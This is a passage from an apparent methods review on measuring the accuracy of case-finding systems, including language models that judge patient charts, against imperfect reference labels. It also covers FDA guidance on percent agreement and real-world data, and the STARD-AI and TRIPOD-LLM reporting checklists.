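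To do better, the evaluator would have to estimate the chance of a positive label separately for early and advanced cancers. That requires some information about cases the registry missed, which the registry can't provide.

### Language models as chart reviewers

A language model can judge whether a patient has a disease much more cheaply than a clinician. One way to prepare the patient's data for the model is with KEEPER, a tool from OHDSI, an international network that studies health databases. KEEPER extracts the symptoms, past illnesses, tests and treatments relevant to a disease and arranges them in the order a clinician would consider them. *Scalable and interpretable alternative to chart review for phenotype evaluation* found that its summaries performed no worse than full chart review and took much less time. OHDSI's April 2026 training program included a session on judging cases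 with KEEPER (Ryan, 2026, *Phenotype Aphril Week 2*).

Schuemie, Ostropolets and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized patient profile review using large language models for case adjudication*, gave these summaries to language models. They developed the instructions on 358 patients, chosen because their cases were difficult, and scored GPT-4 against a human reviewer:

| Instructions | Sensitivity | Specificity |
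|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | 98.5% | 3.2% |
| Also discuss the evidence and write a clinical narrative | 97.5% | 19.4% |
| Also remember that a diagnosis alone is not enough | 81.9% | 83.1% |
| Also follow guidance on uncertainty | 86.8% | 83.9% |

With the first set of instructions, GPT-4 accepted almost everyone. Adding a reminder about diagnoses raised its specificity by 64 percentage points and lowered its sensitivity by 16. An evaluator who used GPT-4's answers as reference labels would get very different results depending on how the instructions were worded. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may need less guidance, but an evaluator still has to measure their error rates with the exact instructions in use.

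On three test sets covering ten diseases, the models' sensitivity ranged from 78% to 98% and their specificity from 48% to 98%. Overall, they did about as well as individual clinicians. But in two of the test sets, the reference was a majority vote of clinicians who had read the same KEEPER summaries as the models. If a summary left out an important test result, the models and the clinicians could all make the same mistake.

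Schuemie and colleagues then used GPT-4 to label 25,000 people who had any sign of rheumatoid arthritis in their records. This cost about $900, compared with an estimated $2.5 million for manual review. GPT-4 classified 360 of them as cases. Against these labels, an existing rule for finding the disease had a PPV of 56.5% (95% interval 52.4% to 60.5%) and a sensitivity of 93.0%.

The interval reflects only sample size, not errors in GPT-4's labels. If GPT-4 accepted 80% of true cases and no non-cases, and its errors were unrelated to the rule's, the true PPV would be 71%. If it wrongly accepted one non-case in 200, about a third of its 360 cases would be false. Labeling more patients would narrow the interval but not correct these errors.

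### Two prompts that agreed with each other

In *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline*, Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model's answers more reliable by requiring two answers to agree. They studied children and adults with Rett syndrome, a severe developmental disorder, who were taking the drug trofinetide at a Texas hospital. Claude Opus 4.6 read each note twice, once instructed to act as an expert on clinical text and once as a specialist physician. A finding counted only if both answers were yes.

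Two nurses and two neurologists had decided together whether each patient had diarrhea caused by the drug in each six-month period. An early version of the pipeline compared with their labels as follows:

| The model's two answers | Patient periods | Matched the clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 44 | 23 (52%) |
| One yes, one no (counted as no) | 11 | 8 (73%) |
| Both no | 134 | 113 (84%) |

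Treating matching answers from the two prompts as proof would have meant accepting 21 periods that the clinicians had labeled negative. The researchers attribute this mainly to a difference in threshold. The clinicians answered no if the patient tolerated the diarrhea, if treatment controlled it, or if it was there before the drug. The model's instructions also excluded mild or controlled diarrhea, but the model accepted cases that the clinicians considered too minor. Because both prompts set a similar threshold, they usually produced the same answer even when it differed from the clinicians' label.

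A later experiment supports this explanation. The researchers updated the notes and corrected the dates on which patients had started the drug, which left 183 periods. They then told the model to answer yes only if the diarrhea was causing ongoing concern or had prompted a change in care. False positives fell from 21 to 12, while true positives fell only from 31 to 30. But they chose and scored this wording on the same 183 periods, and the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

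With the original wording, the specialist prompt alone had an accuracy of 79.2%, and requiring the second prompt to agree raised it only to 79.6%. A written threshold shared by the model and the clinicians would probably have helped more. The clinicians had no written guideline, and because they decided each label together, nobody can calculate how often they would have disagreed.

A difference in threshold doesn't explain all the errors. Of the 29 that remained with the stricter wording, Palacios and colleagues attribute 14 to the threshold, 12 to evidence in a neighboring six-month period and 3 to missing evidence. They write that most of the discrepancies are not misreadings, but they sorted the errors with an automatic rule that had no category for misread notes and so could not have found any. They acknowledge this in the supplement and describe the 91.8% accuracy that would result from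 counting all 14 threshold errors as correct as a bound rather than a corrected score.

The pipeline's reported accuracy was 84.2%. Most of the diarrhea occurred soon after patients started the drug, so without using the notes, a rule that labeled every patient positive at six months and negative at every other time would have scored 82.5%.

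## What reporting standards and regulators require

An evaluator who has no trusted reference can also report how often the system and the labels agree, instead of claiming to measure accuracy. The FDA recommends this in its 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests, which also advises against recalculating scores after re-testing only the disagreements. FDA guidance isn't binding, so companies can use another approach if it satisfies the law.

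### Percent agreement

FDA reserves the words "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard, by which it means the best available method of establishing who has the condition. If the comparison is with anything else, the evaluator does the same arithmetic but gives the results different names:

positive percent agreement = patients positive on both / all patients with a positive label

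negative percent agreement = patients negative on both / all patients with a negative label.

In FDA's example of 220 people, the new test's 90.9% score against the reference is its positive percent agreement, and its negative percent agreement is 171 / 176 = 97.2%.

The argument for the new names is that "sensitivity" implies that the evaluator knows who has the disease. A new test will agree poorly with an older one if the new test is worse, but also if it is better. According to FDA, no statistical method can determine from the comparison alone whether the new test is better or worse.

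FDA also discourages evaluators from relying on overall agreement, which has the same weakness as plain accuracy when a disease is rare.

Evaluators also have to state which method's positives form the denominator. In the FDA example, the reference is positive for 40 of the new test's 45 positives, or 88.9%, which differs from the 90.9% above. A case-finding study would normally call the 88.9% a PPV, but FDA holds that calculating a PPV requires a reference standard. Evaluators can avoid the problem by describing the number in plain words, such as "the registry lists 45% of the flagged patients."

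### What percent agreement doesn't tell a clinician

A clinician who wants to know how many patients the system misses can't learn that from percent agreement. The system in the running example has a positive percent agreement of 70.3% against the registry with 198 false entries, although it misses only 100 of the 1,000 true cases. Another system that missed 297 of the same 1,000 patients would also have a positive percent agreement of 70.3% if it were compared with a perfect list of them.

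Changing the name also leaves the number as it was, and many readers will probably treat 70.3% agreement as 70.3% sensitivity anyway.

FDA treats agreement as a last resort. It recommends that evaluators:

1. use a reference standard on everyone, if one is available;
2. use it on some of the patients and adjust the estimates, if using it on everyone is impractical;
3. try to construct one if none exists, for example by having an expert panel set clinical criteria without reference to the new test's results;
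4. report agreement only if all of this fails.

A developer with access to patients' charts can usually manage the second option. FDA suggests applying the reference standard either to a random sample of all patients or to all the disagreements plus a random sample of the agreements, which is the kind of audit described earlier. Percent agreement is therefore a reasonable way to describe a comparison with an unaudited registry, but reporting it does not justify skipping the audit.

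The rule is also less strict than it sounds, because medical and regulatory opinion decides what counts as a reference standard. The Swedish cancer register could be the best available list of pancreatic cancer patients and still lack about 22% of the known cases. The FDA asks companies to consult the agency if a reference standard is known to be wrong for more than a negligible share of patients, but it sets no maximum error rate, so a company could follow the guidance and still report a "sensitivity" far from the true value.

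### Unclear answers and revised tables

FDA advises against dropping unclear results. Suppose a language model reads the charts of 100 patients with a disease, flags 80, misses 5 and answers "uncertain" for the other 15. Its sensitivity is 80 / 85 = 94% if the evaluator leaves out the uncertain answers, 80% if they count as negative, and 95% if they count as positive. One option FDA suggests is to report both the 80% and the 95%. The 94% is close to the best case, and a reader who saw only that figure couldn't tell how much the result depended on the uncertain answers.

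FDA recommends that the final analysis exclude any two-by-two table revised after re-testing the disagreements. It adds that a perfect review of the disagreements can show which method is right more often, but not by how much. That claim is too strict for overall accuracy, because such a review does give the size of the difference, as in the Johns Hopkins example.

The FDA also objects to comparison procedures that use the new test's result, for instance to decide who gets a further test. It recommends that studies using latent class models report results under several models and sets of assumptions.

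### Health records in drug studies

FDA's *Real-World Data* (2024) is guidance for companies that want to use health records or insurance claims to support a decision about a drug. It doesn't apply to medical devices. The guidance covers a case-finding system when, for example, a company uses the system to determine which patients in a drug study had a heart attack.

Companies should submit the study protocol before the study starts, with two definitions of each important condition. The conceptual definition gives the clinical criteria. For anaphylaxis, these might be sudden onset, rapid progression, at least one major skin sign, and at least one major sign involving the heart, circulation or breathing. The operational definition specifies how to find such patients in the data, for example with diagnosis codes or by extracting information from the notes. If AI extracts the information, the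 protocol should describe the algorithm's assumptions, the data used to build it and the results of its validation.

The company then has to check the operational definition against a reference, and FDA describes three ways to do it:

| Who gets checked | What the company learns |
|---|---|
| Every patient in the study | Each patient's status, as far as the reference is right |
| Everyone the definition identifies as a case (or everyone it doesn't) | Which of those patients are wrongly classified, but nothing about the others |
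| A sample of patients | Estimated error rates, but not which unchecked patients are wrong |

The amount of checking a study needs depends on its purpose. Suppose a drug doubles the risk of a heart attack from 5% to 10%. If a system finds 60% of the heart attacks in both groups, with no false positives, the measured risks would be 3% and 6%, and the ratio would still be 2. If the system also flagged 2% of the patients who had no heart attack, the measured risks would be 4.9% and 7.8%, and the ratio would fall to 1.6. For this reason, FDA notes that high specificity can matter more than high sensitivity for estimating a risk ratio. But a system that misses 40% of cases could be useless to a hospital that wants to call patients in for follow-up.

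The FDA accepts that a high positive predictive value may be enough if very few cases are missed. When both missed cases and false positives are a concern, it wants companies to consider measuring sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, or to verify every patient. Companies that rely on an older validation should justify applying it to the new study. Ideally, the older validation used the same data source and similar patients. If diagnosis or coding has changed since then, companies may need to repeat the validation with newer data.

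The FDA recommends standard tools, trained reviewers and a measure of agreement such as kappa for chart review. It also suggests hiding from reviewers which drug the patient took, because a reviewer who suspects the drug of causing heart attacks may be more inclined to find one. This doesn't hide the AI system's answer from reviewers, so the company has to do that separately.

The guidance covers errors in the reference itself in less detail. FDA acknowledges that the chosen reference may not be entirely valid and advises caution in interpreting the results. More usefully, it recommends a quantitative bias analysis, which calculates how misclassifying patients could change the study's findings. The protocol should specify in advance which error rates the company will use and how it will measure them.

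### AI-enabled devices

Software that flags patients for diagnosis or treatment may count as a medical device, depending on its intended use. FDA's guidance for makers of AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is a draft marked "Not for Implementation". An FDA agenda places the final version on its B-list of lower-priority documents. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

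In August 2026, FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the category that includes language models. FDA asked for comments on how to assess the devices' risks, evaluate them before they go on sale and monitor them afterwards. The 2007 guidance remains final and covers diagnostic devices that give a yes-or-no result, although it long predates the use of language models to read charts.

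### The checklists for published studies

Researchers who publish a study often have to complete a reporting checklist of the information their paper should contain. Two recent checklists are particularly relevant to case-finding.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025), listed in the EQUATOR Network's library, extends an older checklist for diagnostic tests. It has 40 items, 14 of them new and four revised for AI, according to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that follows it. Authors should describe the reference in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, and explain why they chose it. They should also state who labeled the data, whether this happened during ordinary care or afterwards, and whether the people who decided the labels could see the system's results.

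*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 main items divided into 50 subitems. Authors should report the labeling instructions with examples, the number of annotators, their background, and how often they agreed. If a model helped to produce the labels, authors should describe it. They should also give the dates of the oldest and newest text used in development and evaluation, to help readers judge whether the model could have seen the test data during training.

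Gallifant and colleagues' checklist only requires authors to report what proportion of the data more than one person labeled, and zero is allowed, although their discussion mentions a "requirement for dual annotation". They also state that the checklist is not a tool for judging quality. A study with one reviewer and no written case definition could comply by reporting both facts. They plan to keep revising the checklist, and its website has the current version.

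Completed forms can also be uninformative. In one study's copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, the researchers gave the location of most items in their paper but left the rows for sample size and error analysis blank. For the item on whether the people who decided the labels could see the system's results, they cited only a paragraph on how they developed the model.

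### How well studies describe their labels

The evidence on this is limited. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies of language models in kidney medicine. Most explained their background and aims adequately, but information about the data was often incomplete, and many left out details of their prompts. The review does not report how many described their labels well. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a review of radiology research, also found reporting inadequate and attributes some of the inconsistency to a lack of standard guidelines.

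*Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a system for scoring how completely a paper on a prediction model follows the checklist, so that reviewers can compare medical fields and track changes over time. However, a total score could hide poor reporting of labels. Only 3 of TRIPOD-LLM's 50 subitems are about annotation, so if all 50 applied, a study that ignored those three could still satisfy 94% of the list. A review that scored only the label items would be more useful for judging measured accuracy.

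### What a reader needs to judge a result

Neither checklist covers everything that a reader needs to know about the labels. The numbers below are the relevant items in each:

| Information about the labels | STARD-AI | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Case definition | 16a, 16c | 7c, 8a |
| Source and dates | 9, 11, 27 | 5a, 5c, 16b |
| Reviewers' background | 12 | 7d, 8c |
| Whether reviewers could see the system's output | 17b | None |
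| Agreement between reviewers | None | 7d, 8b |
| Share of each group reviewed | No specific item | No specific item |
| Results with original and revised labels | None | None |

Authors of a case-finding study that uses a language model should therefore complete both checklists and add the last two rows themselves.

To show what share of charts was reviewed, researchers should report the total number of patients and the number of charts read in each of the four groups formed by the system's result and the label. Readers can correct the sensitivity in the 2020 Veterans Affairs study of heart device infections because it includes similar counts for each range of predicted risk.

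If reviewers changed any labels, the paper should give the original two-by-two table and the number of changes in each group. It can add a second set of scores if the reviewers also checked a random sample of the agreements and the authors weighted the results. If the reviewers checked only the disagreements, the paper should keep the original scores and report the label errors separately, as Goodman and colleagues did at Johns Hopkins.
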